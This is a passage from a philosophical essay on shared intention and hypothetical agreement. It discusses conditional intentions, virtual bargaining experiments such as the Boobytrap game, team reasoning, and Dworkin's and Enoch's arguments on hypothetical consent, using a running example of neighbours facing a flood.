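On this account, one person's decision can be enough, but someone must actually have made it. Ruth could try to work out what Ines would decide if Ines knew about the flood, but she would then be acting on her own conclusion about Ines, not on a decision Ines had made.

### "I will if you will"

Velleman answers the settling problem with conditional intentions, in which each person intends that they do the thing if the others intend likewise. Nobody decides for anyone else, because each person settles the matter only if the others intend the same. This may be the closest that people's actual attitudes come to a hypothetical agreement. Rachar defends conditional intentions as one way to share an intention and accepts that there may be others.

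Ruth intends to take her umbrella if the sky turns grey. Rachar calls intentions like this internally conditional, because Ruth already has the intention. "If it rains, I will intend to stay in" is externally conditional, because the speaker is only predicting an intention.

Suppose Omar hears about the flood on Wednesday and decides to help build a wall on Saturday if Ruth and Ines will. Ines has not heard about it, but she would make the same decision if she had. On Thursday, a cousin asks each of them to lend a wheelbarrow for the weekend, and neither could do their share of the work without it. Omar does not know whether the others will help, but he already has a reason to refuse, because without the wheelbarrow he could not do what he conditionally intends. Lending hers would not conflict with anything Ines intends. If the others then say they will help, Omar can act on the intention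 he already has, whereas Ines has to form one when she hears the news. Omar's conditional intention is therefore an actual commitment, which Ines lacks even though she would form the same intention if she knew about the flood.

Omar's attitude alone does not make a shared intention. For Rachar, each neighbour would need an intention about what they all do: "I intend that we build the wall, if you intend likewise." It would also have to be common knowledge that they all had this intention.

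Roth objects that conditional intentions are circular. If I will intend to go for a walk only if you do, and you will only if I do, then I will intend to go only if I intend to go. Both conditionals can be true even if neither of us ever intends to go. Rachar agrees that this argument defeats the external kind of conditional intention. It does not defeat the internal kind, because each person already has an intention, and only whether it takes effect depends on the other.

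Roth then argues that internally conditional intentions are too easy to escape. If I intend to give you $1,000 so long as I don't snap my fingers in the next minute, I can get out of paying by snapping them. Similarly, if I dropped my half of the plan to walk, you would drop yours, and neither of us would have gone against what we intended. Rachar replies that making a condition fail is not a way of carrying out an intention. A nurse who intends to change a patient's drip tomorrow if he is still alive does not carry out that intention by killing him.

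Roth can accept this and still say that dropping the plan breaks no rule. Someone who intends to protest if there is more violence may reasonably try to prevent the violence. Rachar therefore adds that each partner wants the other to intend the walk, rather than treating that intention as a misfortune to prepare for, and is committed to not undermining it. This meets the objection, but the commitment then comes partly from this addition, not from the conditional intention alone.

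The content of the intentions creates a second circle. I intend that we walk if you intend that we walk. But you intend it only if I do, so your conditional intention does not meet my condition. I could weaken my condition to "if you intend that we walk if I intend it", but then my intention would have one more layer than yours and they would no longer match, and adding more layers would always leave one of us with one fewer.

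Rachar takes his answer from Velleman's word "likewise". Each person's condition is that the other has an intention of the same form. Nobody can write out such an intention in full, because every explanation of "likewise" contains another "likewise". But we can see that two intentions match without writing either out. Velleman compares these intentions to a notice in British books that forbids buyers to resell the book without imposing a similar condition on the next buyer. Readers understand the notice although they could never list every condition it would generate. Roth is less confident that this solves the problem, but the comparison at least shows that people can understand a condition that refers to others like itself.

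Gilbert and Roth also doubt that conditional intentions could explain obligations between partners. Someone who intends to cycle if it is sunny, for example, has no obligation to the weather. Rachar answers that partners are more closely connected because their intentions depend on each other, so each partner helps to determine what the other is rationally required to do. He suggests that obligations could arise from this, but does not try to show that they do.

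### Following a plan without caring about it

Shapiro thinks Bratman requires too much for people to act together. In Shapiro's example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. He tells Baker to scrape the paint off his house and Charlie to repaint it. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't mind, since he will get his money anyway. If Baker intended that they paint the house, he would try to change Charlie's mind, tell Abel or pick up a brush. He does none of these, so he never had that intention. Yet if Charlie stays and finishes, Shapiro says, they have intentionally painted the house together.

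Large organisations are full of people like Baker. Bratman's answer to the settling problem is also hard to apply to these organisations. Most employees of a company like Microsoft have never heard of one another, so their intentions cannot depend on one another in the way his answer requires. Shapiro calls collective work on this scale "massively shared agency".

He explains it by a shared plan. Each member of the group intentionally follows her part of the plan, the members resolve their conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this is common knowledge. The joint activity takes place because they follow the plan. A plan is shared if someone designed it at least partly so that the members could carry out the activity, and if each member accepts it. Baker accepts Abel's plan by intending to scrape and committing to let Charlie paint. Baker does not have to care whether the house ever gets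 painted.

This removes the demand that each person be committed to the group's goal, but some personal commitment remains, since everyone must still accept the plan and intend to do their part. Shapiro says that Baker and Charlie act together *without* sharing an intention. Even if he is right about them, the case supports a looser view of shared activity but not of shared intention.

His account allows for more ignorance. Members can accept a plan without knowing all of it, provided they could find out the parts that concern them. If the neighbours had signed up to the council's flood plan to get cheaper insurance, intending to do whatever it required of them, they could have accepted a plan to build a wall without having heard of the wall or the flood. But if the council had written the same plan and left it in a drawer, the neighbours wouldn't share it, even though it was designed for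 them and they would gladly accept it.

### Do the theories compete?

Gilbert, Bratman, Rachar and Shapiro seem to give conflicting accounts of how people act together. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) argues that some rival theories may be correct about different things. He distinguishes three approaches. The first, which Bratman takes, is reductive and explains a shared intention through the attitudes of individuals. The second treats it as a single intention that belongs to several people. According to the third, the people make up a further agent with its own intentions, as the polyps of a Portuguese man o' war make up one animal.

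Butterfill argues that people can live by any of these theories. Two people who have just read Bratman might face a pile of dirty dishes and deliberately form the intentions he describes. Another pair might regard themselves as having one intention between them, while a third might ask what they prefer as a unit and then each do their part. If each pair thinks and acts accordingly, Butterfill says, we have reason to accept that each theory could be true of the people who live by it.

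People can live by a false theory of themselves, so a critic could say that all three pairs share the same kind of intention, whatever they believe about it. Butterfill replies that the critic must say what a theory of shared intention should explain without already assuming one of the theories. Philosophers usually point to examples such as washing the dishes together, but all three pairs do that. This is a good challenge to anyone who claims to have the only correct theory, though it does not prove that several are correct.

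Butterfill accepts that a theory could be true of the people living by it only if there are no overriding reasons against it, and he gives ignorance and inertness as examples of such reasons. This condition limits the support his view could give to hypothetical agreement. Three people could believe that they already intend whatever they would agree to if they knew the facts, and they could try to live by that belief, perhaps by checking the forecast every evening and asking one another what they would be willing to do. But if they had missed the forecast on Friday, their belief would be inert, because it would have no effect on what they thought or did about a wall. The case for Ruth, Omar and Ines is weaker still, since they don't have the belief.

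## Virtual bargaining: acting on what we would agree

The theories so far explain what people share once they have a plan, but they explain less about where the plan comes from when nobody has proposed one. Two people who want to move a heavy table often go to opposite ends without a word, so each must somehow know which end to take. A group of psychologists and economists, most of them at Warwick Business School, think that each person works out what the two would agree if they could negotiate, then acts on it without negotiating. They call this virtual bargaining. Hypothetical agreement is central to this account of how people act together, so it is the most promising account for anyone who thinks the neighbours could share an intention to build a wall because they would agree to build it.

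### Hi-Lo and the circle of mutual prediction

The problem is easiest to see in a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose Hi or Lo. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which each player gets $10 if both choose Hi, $1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. In experiments, almost everyone chooses Hi.

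Standard game theory cannot explain why. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Both choosing Hi is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Lo, because a player who switched alone would get nothing instead of $1. Hi is best for me only if I expect you to choose it. I can expect that only if you have a reason to choose it, and you have a reason only if you expect me to choose it. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle.

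Caring about each other doesn't solve the players' problem. They always receive the same amount, so a player who values the other's money as much as her own faces the same choice. Assuming that you will choose at random doesn't solve it either. On that assumption, Hi is worth $5 to me on average and Lo only 50 cents, so I should choose Hi. But you can follow the same reasoning, and if it is sound, you will certainly choose Hi, which contradicts my assumption.

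Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, find the same circle in everyday life. Suppose an author hands a colleague a copy of her latest book. If she is giving it to him, he should thank her warmly and keep it. If she is only showing it to him, he should admire it and hand it back. Either mistake would be embarrassing. He has to work out what she means by the gesture, but she has to choose the gesture based on how she expects him to interpret it. She could wave the book casually to suggest he should just have a look, but they would both have to interpret that hint the same way, which raises the same problem.

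Some psychologists avoid the circle by supposing that people reason only a few steps deep. Perhaps I consider what you think I will do, and stop there. Chater and colleagues reply that it is at least as hard for me to know what you think I will do as to decide what to do. I might guess what you think by a rule of thumb, but then the rule determines my choice more than the reasoning does, and someone still has to explain why your rule matches mine.

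### What would we agree?

In virtual bargaining, each person asks what the two of them would agree to do if they could discuss it, instead of trying to predict what the other will do. Because both ask the same question, they can reach the same answer separately. In Hi-Lo, they would obviously agree to choose Hi.

In the book example, the answer depends on what is common knowledge between the author and her colleague. Suppose she has just said that she would love to hear his thoughts, and has signed the book. Signing it makes sense if she plans to give it away but is pointless if she only wants to show him the cover. A disinterested onlooker would conclude that the book is a present, and the author and her colleague can each draw the same conclusion.

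People often talk as if a group could want things, and Chater and colleagues want to explain this without supposing that the group has a mind. On their view, what "we" want is whatever we would agree to in a bargain, given the power each of us actually has. They reject the simpler idea that a group wants whatever would benefit its members most in total, because of how a gangster and his frightened sidekick behave. If the gangster passes the sidekick a stolen watch, the sidekick hands it straight back, but if the sidekick passes him one, the gangster keeps it. The watch might do the sidekick more good, since he is poor, but both men know the gangster would end up with it if they argued.

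The same question can therefore have different answers for different people. Suppose two diners have to sit opposite each other at a small table by the sea. They can take the pair of chairs that gives one a splendid view and the other none, or the pair that gives each a partial view. Good friends will probably choose the partial views. If the diners are a chief executive and a new employee, the executive will probably get the best chair. She can politely choose a worse one, but it would be a gaffe for the employee to suggest that she do so.

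### Agreements that neither side can exploit

In *Virtual bargaining*, Misyak and Chater (2014) sketch a mathematical version of the theory for two players. They begin with the agreements that the players could sensibly make without enforcement. An agreement is *feasible* if neither player can gain by departing from it in a way that leaves the other worse off. Every Nash equilibrium is feasible, because neither player can gain by departing from it. An agreement can also be feasible without being a Nash equilibrium, if a player could gain by departing from it, but only in ways that don't hurt the other.

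When several agreements are feasible, Misyak and Chater use the Nash bargaining solution to choose the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, give an example in which two people can each count on 2 without a deal. One agreement would assure them of 7 and 9, and another of 8 each. The first gives gains of 5 and 7, whose product is 35, while the second gives gains of 6 and 6, whose product is 36. The players therefore choose 8 each, although both agreements total 16. The theory could instead use one of the other rules economists have proposed for choosing a bargain.

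This version of the theory uses only the players' payoffs, so it leaves out much of what people seem to do. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York on a given day if they could not arrange a time or place. The most popular answer was midday at Grand Central Station. Misyak and colleagues think people find such answers by working out what they would sensibly agree on. But no difference in payoffs favours Grand Central over another station, so the formal theory cannot yet explain the choice.

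### The Boobytrap game

Misyak and Chater wanted a game in which virtual bargaining and standard game theory make different predictions, so they modified the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the unmodified game, two players each get 30 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the other gets 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Virtual bargaining also predicts that both will defect. The players would like to agree to cooperate, but the agreement isn't feasible because each could exploit the other.

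The Boobytrap game adds a third choice. A player can cooperate and also pay 1 to set a trap, which does nothing to a partner who cooperates but leaves a defector with −100. The payoffs to the player making the choice are as follows.

| Choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner sets a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Defect | 40 | 20 | −100 |
| Set a trap | 29 | 9 | 29 |

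Setting a trap always yields 1 less than cooperating, so according to standard theory, neither player will set one. Without traps, the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players defect and get 20.

Two players who could talk would do better than that. If both agree to set traps, each gets 29. A player who breaks this agreement by defecting gets −100. A player who breaks it by cooperating without a trap gets 30, but the partner still gets 29, so nobody is exploited. The agreement is therefore feasible even though it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Each player gains 9 over mutual defection, so the Nash product is 81, compared with zero for mutual defection.

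The players can do even better by setting traps only some of the time. Let *p* be the probability that your partner cooperates without a trap, so that she sets a trap with probability 1 − *p*. If you cooperate, you get 30. If you defect, you get 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. Defecting is therefore worse for you when:

40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) < 30

140*p* < 130

*p* < 13/14

Your partner needs to set a trap slightly more than one time in 14 to remove your incentive to defect. If you both do this, you each get almost 30. But neither of you has a selfish reason to pay for traps, because once your partner has decided to cooperate, your trap is wasted money.

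### What the players did

Misyak and Chater had 18 students at the University of Warwick play for money on networked computers. They had a new, anonymous partner for each game and saw the result afterwards. The buttons had no labels, so words like "defect" could not influence anyone. The students played four smaller games 20 times each, in random order, and then the full Boobytrap game 10 times. One of the smaller games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In two others, which mirrored each other, one player could set a trap but not defect, and the other could defect but not set a trap.

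| Game | Cooperate | Defect | Set a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player can defect | 99.7% | – | 0.3% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7.5% | 92.5% | – |
| Only the partner can set a trap | 86.1% | 13.9% | – |
| Only the partner can defect | 67.5% | – | 32.5% |
| Full Boobytrap game | 69.4% | 8.9% | 21.7% |

These results are very different from the standard prediction that nobody sets traps and everyone who can defect does. The students also seem to have understood what the traps were for, since they almost never paid for one when their partner couldn't defect.

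The low rate of defection is not by itself evidence of virtual bargaining, because people set traps so often in the full game that a selfish player would have earned about 8 on average by defecting and about 28 by cooperating. This leaves unexplained why people paid for the traps. They also set them at least three times as often as the theory's best bargain requires.

One possible explanation is spite. Some people may be willing to give up 1 for the chance of seeing a defector lose heavily. To test this, Misyak and Chater suggest replacing the partner with a coin toss that decides between cooperating and defecting. A player who cares only about the payoffs should set traps as often as before, but a virtual bargainer should set far fewer, because a coin can't make agreements.

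People may also set some traps by mistake. Quantal response equilibrium models players who usually choose the better option but sometimes err, and who make an error less often the more they would lose by it. If mistakes produce enough traps, other players will stop defecting. But since setting a trap always earns less than cooperating, the model implies that people will set traps less often than they cooperate. Misyak and Chater propose a game with a weaker trap, which leaves a defector with 25 instead of −100. If the other payoffs stayed the same, a player would have to set traps more than two-thirds of the time to deter a partner. Virtual bargaining therefore predicts that traps will be the most common choice, whereas quantal response equilibrium predicts that defection will be.

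Misyak and Chater left both experiments for future work. Another worry is that the same 18 people kept meeting one another. A student who had lost 100 to a trap might be less likely to defect against the next partner, so setting traps could benefit a student over the whole session without any virtual bargain. In the smaller trap games, defection did fall from 23% in the first half of the session to 7% in the second. But some students set traps the first time they could, before they had learned how the others would play.

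Chater and colleagues suggest a different sort of experiment, which would test whether belonging to the same group helps people with tasks like independently choosing the same date, where goodwill makes no difference. Group membership should help if people coordinate by asking what "we" would agree. Psychologists have found that people cooperate more with members of their own group, even if the groups are random and differ only in T-shirt colour, but as far as Chater and colleagues knew in 2022, nobody had run the experiment on coordination.

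### Team reasoning

The main rival to virtual bargaining is team reasoning, in which each person asks "what should we do?" and then does her part. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the best-known versions. In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner chooses Hi because the pair does best if both choose it. If it is common knowledge that both players reason like this, they escape the circle in which each player's choice depends on what she expects the other to choose.

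Team reasoning and virtual bargaining differ on what a group would choose. In a simple version of team reasoning, the team wants the largest total payoff. Suppose two players can coordinate on payoffs of 10 and 1 or on 5 each, and otherwise get nothing. The team would choose 10 and 1. Misyak and Chater reply that the player who stood to get 1 would never agree to this, so virtual bargainers would choose 5 each.

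In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the total is 60 if both players cooperate, 50 if only one does and 40 if neither does, so a team reasoner cooperates. On Bacharach's version, she might cooperate with someone she knows will defect, because the pair gets 50 instead of 40. Team reasoning helps to explain why people in many experiments cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which virtual bargaining does not explain. But team reasoning doesn't fit the Warwick students, who hardly ever cooperated.

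Sugden's version is closer to virtual bargaining. According to Gold and Colman, he thinks people should ask what agreement it would be rational for each of them to make if all were sure that everyone would keep it. In his view, they act on this hypothetical agreement only if each person benefits from it and has reason to believe that the others will do their part. An existing convention or a public announcement could provide that reason.

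### Why keep a bargain that nobody made?

Gold and Colman accept that the players in Hi-Lo can easily tell what they would agree, but they object that this does not give either player a reason to choose Hi. Even if real bargains give people reasons to act, these players have not bargained. Gold and Colman compare their objection to Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts. They add that the players have no rational grounds to expect each other to keep to a bargain that neither has made.

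This problem is more serious in some games than in others. In Hi-Lo, I only need a reason to expect you to choose Hi, because it is then in my own interest to choose it too. In the Boobytrap game, being certain that you will cooperate is not enough, because I then do better by saving the cost of a trap. I also need a reason to keep my side of the bargain even though breaking it would leave me better off.

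Team reasoning partly answers this problem. If I identify with the group, I am trying to achieve what *we* want, and choosing Hi is the way to do it. But Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show it is rational to identify with a group. Bacharach thought group identification was a matter of psychology, and Sugden thinks people may choose it but don't have to. A defender of virtual bargaining could similarly assume that Kate already aims to do whatever she and Leo would agree, which gives her a reason to do her part. But then her reason comes from an aim she actually has, and she uses the hypothetical agreement only to work out how to pursue it.

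Chater and colleagues say that the "decisive inferential step" is from what we would agree on to what each of us does. They also say that committing to a tacit agreement involves accepting an obligation to uphold it and accepting that others may complain if you don't. In a real example they give, a man tidies his neighbour's garden every week and receives a bottle of wine in return. The man who tidies doesn't drink wine, and the bottles pile up, but he feels obliged to continue. This is good evidence that people can feel bound by an arrangement that nobody has put into words. But the neighbours have been exchanging work for wine for weeks, so the example does not show that people are bound by an arrangement they would have made but never did.

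### Tacit commitments

In a more developed answer, Melkonyan and colleagues argue that even selfish people can become tacitly committed to what they would have agreed to, and they apply this idea to games in which players take turns.

One of these is the Centipede game. Kate and Leo start with two piles of money, $1 and $4. They alternate, starting with Kate, for up to three turns each. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the other player the smaller pile, or pass, which doubles both piles. If they both pass every time, Kate ends up with $256 and Leo with $64.

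But Leo can get $128 by taking the larger pile on his last turn, which leaves Kate with $32. Kate can see this coming, so she should take $64 on the turn before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so standard theory predicts that Kate will take the $4 at once. In experiments, people often keep passing for much longer.

Melkonyan and colleagues suppose that people judge an agreement by its *worst payoff*. Kate's worst payoff is the lower of what she gets if Leo keeps the agreement and what she gets if he does whatever is best for himself while she keeps it. They therefore redefine a feasible agreement as one in which neither player can raise her own worst payoff by changing only her part of it. They then apply the Nash product to these worst payoffs.

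If Kate and Leo agree always to pass, Kate's worst payoff is $32, because Leo's best way of cheating her is to wait until his last turn. If she planned instead to take the money on her last turn, Leo's best response would be to take the larger pile just before that, leaving her with $8. So she does better to keep passing.

This partly answers Gold and Colman. Kate doesn't need to expect Leo to keep the agreement to the end, because it is a good agreement for her even if he cheats. But she does need to expect him to act as though she will keep it. If he thinks that she will take the money on her next turn, he will take $8 on his first, leaving her with $2, less than the $4 she could have had at the start. The "worst payoff" doesn't include this possibility. Melkonyan and colleagues accept that both players must think like virtual bargainers. Kate may have good evidence that Leo does, perhaps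 because most people do, but she can't infer it from what the two of them would agree.

Their other main example concerns punishing people who break agreements. A motorist stops at a petrol station on an isolated road. Filling the tank costs the attendant 4 and is worth 8 to the motorist, and the price is 6, so each gains 2 from the sale. If the motorist tries to leave without paying, the attendant can start a fight that leaves each of them 10 worse off. But if the attendant thinks only about the future, he will let her go, because a fight would add to his losses. The motorist knows this and won't pay, so the attendant won't fill her tank.

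But if there is at least a 60% chance that he will fight, the motorist can expect to get no more than 8 − 6 = 2 by leaving without paying, so she might as well pay. Melkonyan and colleagues think that people tacitly agree to the whole arrangement, including the fight. They assume that people can rely on themselves to carry out such an agreement, whereas in standard game theory they cannot.

The answer works only if people don't reconsider. When Melkonyan and colleagues let the players strike a new virtual bargain at every stage, the motorist doesn't pay and Kate takes the $4 at once. In their model of two firms that set prices, the firms still cooperate, but less than before. They argue that a reputation for keeping agreements is valuable, and that emotions like anger help people to keep them. This gives the attendant a good reason to be the kind of person who fights, but no reason to fight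 this motorist once she has decided not to pay. The account is plausible as psychology, since people do get angry and punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. But it doesn't show that a hypothetical bargain gives anyone a reason to keep it.

### What the parties must know

Whatever reason people have to follow a virtual bargain, they first have to work out what it is. Chater and colleagues say people must do this from common knowledge, not just from facts that each of them knows, and that the result must be common knowledge too.

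Suppose an author is giving everyone a copy of her book, and a friend whispers this to the author's colleague. The colleague now knows she means to give him one. But if she casually passes him a copy, he can't yet exclaim at her generosity. Even if she had overheard the whisper, she would think him presumptuous for treating the gift as something they both openly understood.

The same thing can happen at the table by the sea. Suppose the diners are business rivals. One sees the sea every day, and the other is a visitor who lives far inland and hasn't seen it for years. They would agree that the visitor should have the view. Each has researched the other's background, so both know where the visitor lives, but neither knows what the other has found out. It would still be rude for the visitor to rush to the best chair. If he first remarks that he hasn't seen the sea for 20 years, he makes the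 fact common knowledge and can take the chair without being rude.

A virtual bargain can differ from what people would agree if they knew everything. In another example, Misyak and colleagues imagine a despot and a servant about to move a table with wet paint at the end nearer the despot. If the paint were common knowledge, both would expect the servant to take the sticky end. But if only one of them has noticed it, they will probably infer an arrangement in which each takes the nearer end, leaving the despot with the sticky one. That is their virtual bargain, even though they would agree to the first arrangement with full information. When the two conflict, people can follow only the virtual bargain without speaking.

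Chater and colleagues think that people usually take common knowledge for granted when something is in plain view or someone announces it publicly. People don't usually work through the endless layers of knowing what others know that common knowledge seems to require. They may even assume by default that others know what they know, and have to make an effort to remember otherwise. So the common knowledge condition is often easy to meet, though people can be wrong about whether they have met it.

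### Constituting an intention or choosing its content

Suppose an official has read the flood warning aloud in the road, and it is common knowledge that Ruth, Omar and Ines would all agree to build a wall on Saturday. They go home without discussing it, and on Saturday all three come out with shovels. If they had the intentions that Bratman requires, they shared an intention without anyone proposing a plan. Misyak and colleagues suggest that people may come to share plans of this kind through virtual bargaining. Gilbert might still deny that the neighbours were jointly committed.

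Now suppose Omar would have agreed to help if anyone had asked him, but nobody did, so he decides to go fishing. He knows what the three of them would have agreed. Misyak and colleagues accept that a person can recognise a virtual bargain without intending to follow it. The hypothetical agreement is the same as before, but the three neighbours no longer share an intention to build the wall, because Omar doesn't intend to build it. So a hypothetical agreement is not enough for a shared intention, even when everyone knows about it.

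People can also share a plan that they wouldn't actually have agreed to. Chater and colleagues describe students at a party who all believe that students at their university like to drink heavily and look down on anyone who doesn't. In fact, each of them would rather not drink much, and if they talked honestly, they might find that they would all prefer to play table tennis. But each student assumes that the others want to drink, and concludes that "we plan to drink heavily tonight". The students can go on to share that plan because they falsely believe they would agree to it.

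In both cases the virtual bargain helps to determine what people intend, but whether they intend it depends on their actual attitudes. This is consistent with Chater and colleagues' claims. They use "shared intentionality" broadly, for any interpretation, decision or plan that people hold in common, and say they aim to explain how people select a plan and carry it out. They leave it to philosophers to analyse what it means to share one.

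If the neighbours had learned about the flood from private letters instead, the plan would not be common knowledge. Ruth, like the visitor who wants the chair with the view, would have to say something before she could treat the plan as theirs.

On Friday night the neighbours are even further from a virtual bargain. They have to start from their common knowledge, which includes nothing about a flood. If Ruth asked herself what the three would agree to do together on Saturday, the sensible answer would probably be nothing, and she would catch her train. None of them can work out that they would agree to build a wall, though someone who had seen the forecast and knew all three could.

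## Hypothetical consent as justification without commitment

Suppose the engineer's bank of earth keeps all three houses dry, but Ruth complains about her flattened roses. The engineer, who knows the neighbours well, answers that they would all have consented if they had known about the flood.

Hypothetical consent is consent that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. If appealing to it is a good defence, a hypothetical agreement can help to justify what someone does to people without committing those people to anything.

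### Dworkin's objection

Much of the debate concerns John Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, which asks what principles should govern a society's basic institutions. Rawls imagines people who "choose together, in one joint act" the principles they will live under. In this "original position", a "veil of ignorance" hides each person's class, race, sex, talents, and moral and religious convictions. They still know general facts about psychology and economics. Since nobody knows which place in society they will occupy, nobody can hold out for principles that favour their own position.

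Rawls argues that these people would choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

In *The Original Position* (1973), Ronald Dworkin grants, for the sake of argument, that people in the original position would choose Rawls's principles, and asks why that should matter to anyone else. If I sign an actual contract, that is in itself a strong reason to hold me to it, even if I signed because I misjudged my own interests. A hypothetical contract gives no such reason, because it is "no contract at all".

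Suppose two people are playing poker and find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first might reply that the other would have agreed to this rule if they had discussed it before they started. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that the rule is so fair and sensible that nobody would reject it without an immediate interest in doing so. If the player who refused can show that the rule is unfair, he has answered the whole objection.

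Dworkin then supposes instead that the player would have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted to play and his opponent would have insisted on it. An actual agreement on those terms would have bound him. Because he never made one, he can admit that he would have agreed and add that he is lucky nobody raised the subject.

A defender of Rawls might say that the principles were at least in everyone's interest when the people behind the veil chose them. Dworkin answers with an example. Suppose that on Monday I don't know what my painting is worth and would sell it to you for $100. On Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday, even though selling at that price would have been in my interest on Monday. Similarly, when the veil lifts, some people will learn that they would have been better off under a different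 principle.

Dworkin's objection is narrower than his slogan suggests. He accepts that people's reasons for agreeing to terms may be good ones, but denies that the fact that they would agree is a further reason to enforce the terms against them. He also allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and there is every reason to think that he would accept a transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The man was inclined to accept the treatment when the doctor had to act, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

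The engineer seems more like the doctor than like the buyer of the painting. The painting's owner would have agreed only out of ignorance, and the buyer wants to hold him to the price after he has learned the truth. If the engineer had been able to ask the neighbours when she acted on Saturday, she would have told them about the flood, and they would have agreed because they knew about it. But if Omar had come home at noon and declined to shovel, she could not have accused him of breaking his word.

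### What Rawls's contract is for

Rawls's defenders reply that he never meant the imaginary contract to bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls it a device for discovering what our convictions about justice imply. In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls (1985) describes it as "simply a device of representation".

The veil of ignorance shows how hypothetical consent can justify principles without committing anyone to them. In John Locke's social contract, the parties know their own sex and wealth. Rawls thinks most of them might rationally accept a state in which only men with enough property can vote, because they would still gain from living in a political society. If we think sex and wealth are bad reasons for denying people the vote, we should not let the parties use this knowledge to get better terms. The veil represents that conviction by taking the knowledge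 away. Someone who dislikes the resulting principles can argue that the veil hides too much, or that the parties would choose differently. Objecting that he never agreed to the contract would not help, because nobody claims he did.

Dworkin accepts much of this. He quotes Rawls's statement that the conditions of the original position are "ones that we do in fact accept", and he himself finds the original position a proper way to think about justice. He concludes that it is a halfway point in a deeper theory, which must give the arguments for those conditions.

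According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the original position captures our convictions correctly, we are committed to endorsing the principles whether or not we actually accept them. This differs from the kind of commitment that Gilbert thinks people make together. If I believe that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal, I am committed to believing that copper does, even if I have never thought about copper. Denying it would be inconsistent, but I haven't decided to do anything. In this sense, the neighbours' wish to keep their houses dry may commit them to thinking that a wall is a good idea once they hear about the flood, but it does not commit them to building one.

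### Enoch's patients

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases and looks absurd in others. Suppose you are about to cross a bridge that I know is unsafe, and we don't share a language. It may be permissible for me to hold you back until an interpreter arrives, because you would want me to if you knew the danger. But if you are thirsty, water that would have been here under other conditions does not help you. Consent seems more like the water, because people consent by using a power to change what others may do to them, and that power has no effect until they use it.

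Yet Enoch thinks medical cases make it hard to dismiss hypothetical consent. An unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion, and she would accept one if she were awake. Another unconscious patient in the same condition is a Christian Scientist who is strongly committed, on religious grounds, to refusing transfusions. Assume survival would be equally good for both. Neither patient has consented or is able to. Enoch isn't sure whether it would be wrong to treat the Christian Scientist, but he is sure there is some moral difference between the two cases. The obvious explanation is that only the first patient would have consented.

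A patient with a fear of needles complicates this explanation. He too would refuse a transfusion if he were awake, but Enoch thinks it is clearly permissible to give him one while he is unconscious. So doctors can't settle the matter just by asking what a patient would say if awake. Asking what a perfectly rational patient would say doesn't help either, since perfect rationality might remove both the fear and the faith.

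Enoch thinks the importance of a refusal depends on how far the person identifies with the desire behind it. The man with the fear of needles may wish he were rid of it and regard it as something that merely happens to him. The Christian Scientist identifies with her commitment and wants it to guide what she does, so giving her the transfusion would attack something close to the centre of who she is. The right hypothetical question therefore has to reveal the desires a person identifies with and exclude those that feel foreign to her.

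### Sovereignty and nonalienation

Enoch then distinguishes two reasons why a person's consent matters. *Nonalienation* is the concern that people should be able to live by their deepest commitments and not have their lives shaped by what is foreign to them. *Sovereignty* is the concern that a particular person should have the final say over some decisions.

He illustrates sovereignty with a disagreement about salt. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass it to him at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern but sometimes insists. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but how much salt he eats is up to him. If she still refuses, she fails to respect his autonomy.

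Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation because nonalienation depends on whether the treatment fits the person's commitments. The Christian Scientist keeps her commitments while she is unconscious, and asking what she would accept is a way of respecting them. Hypothetical consent cannot serve sovereignty, because having the final say means actually deciding. If Enoch asks for the salt, it does not matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

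The distinction explains why people's reactions vary so much between cases. In sexual matters, sovereignty is so important that however one completes the sentence "She said no, but she would have consented if...", going ahead is impermissible. Enoch thinks sovereignty is central to politics too. A dictatorship might govern in line with everyone's deepest commitments, which would count in its favour, but people would still have no say in it. He concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. He also suggests contracts have much more to do with sovereignty than with nonalienation, which may be why Dworkin's objection is so persuasive.

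In a case that Enoch takes from Japa Pallikkathayil, an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. His willingness to lend it is not enough, because he also cares about being asked. The engineer should therefore consider whether Ruth would want her to act *without asking*. If nobody can reach Ruth before the rain starts, the answer is probably yes. If the engineer has Ruth's number but can't be bothered to ring, the answer may well be no, even though Ruth would have agreed at once on the phone.

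### From one person to a group

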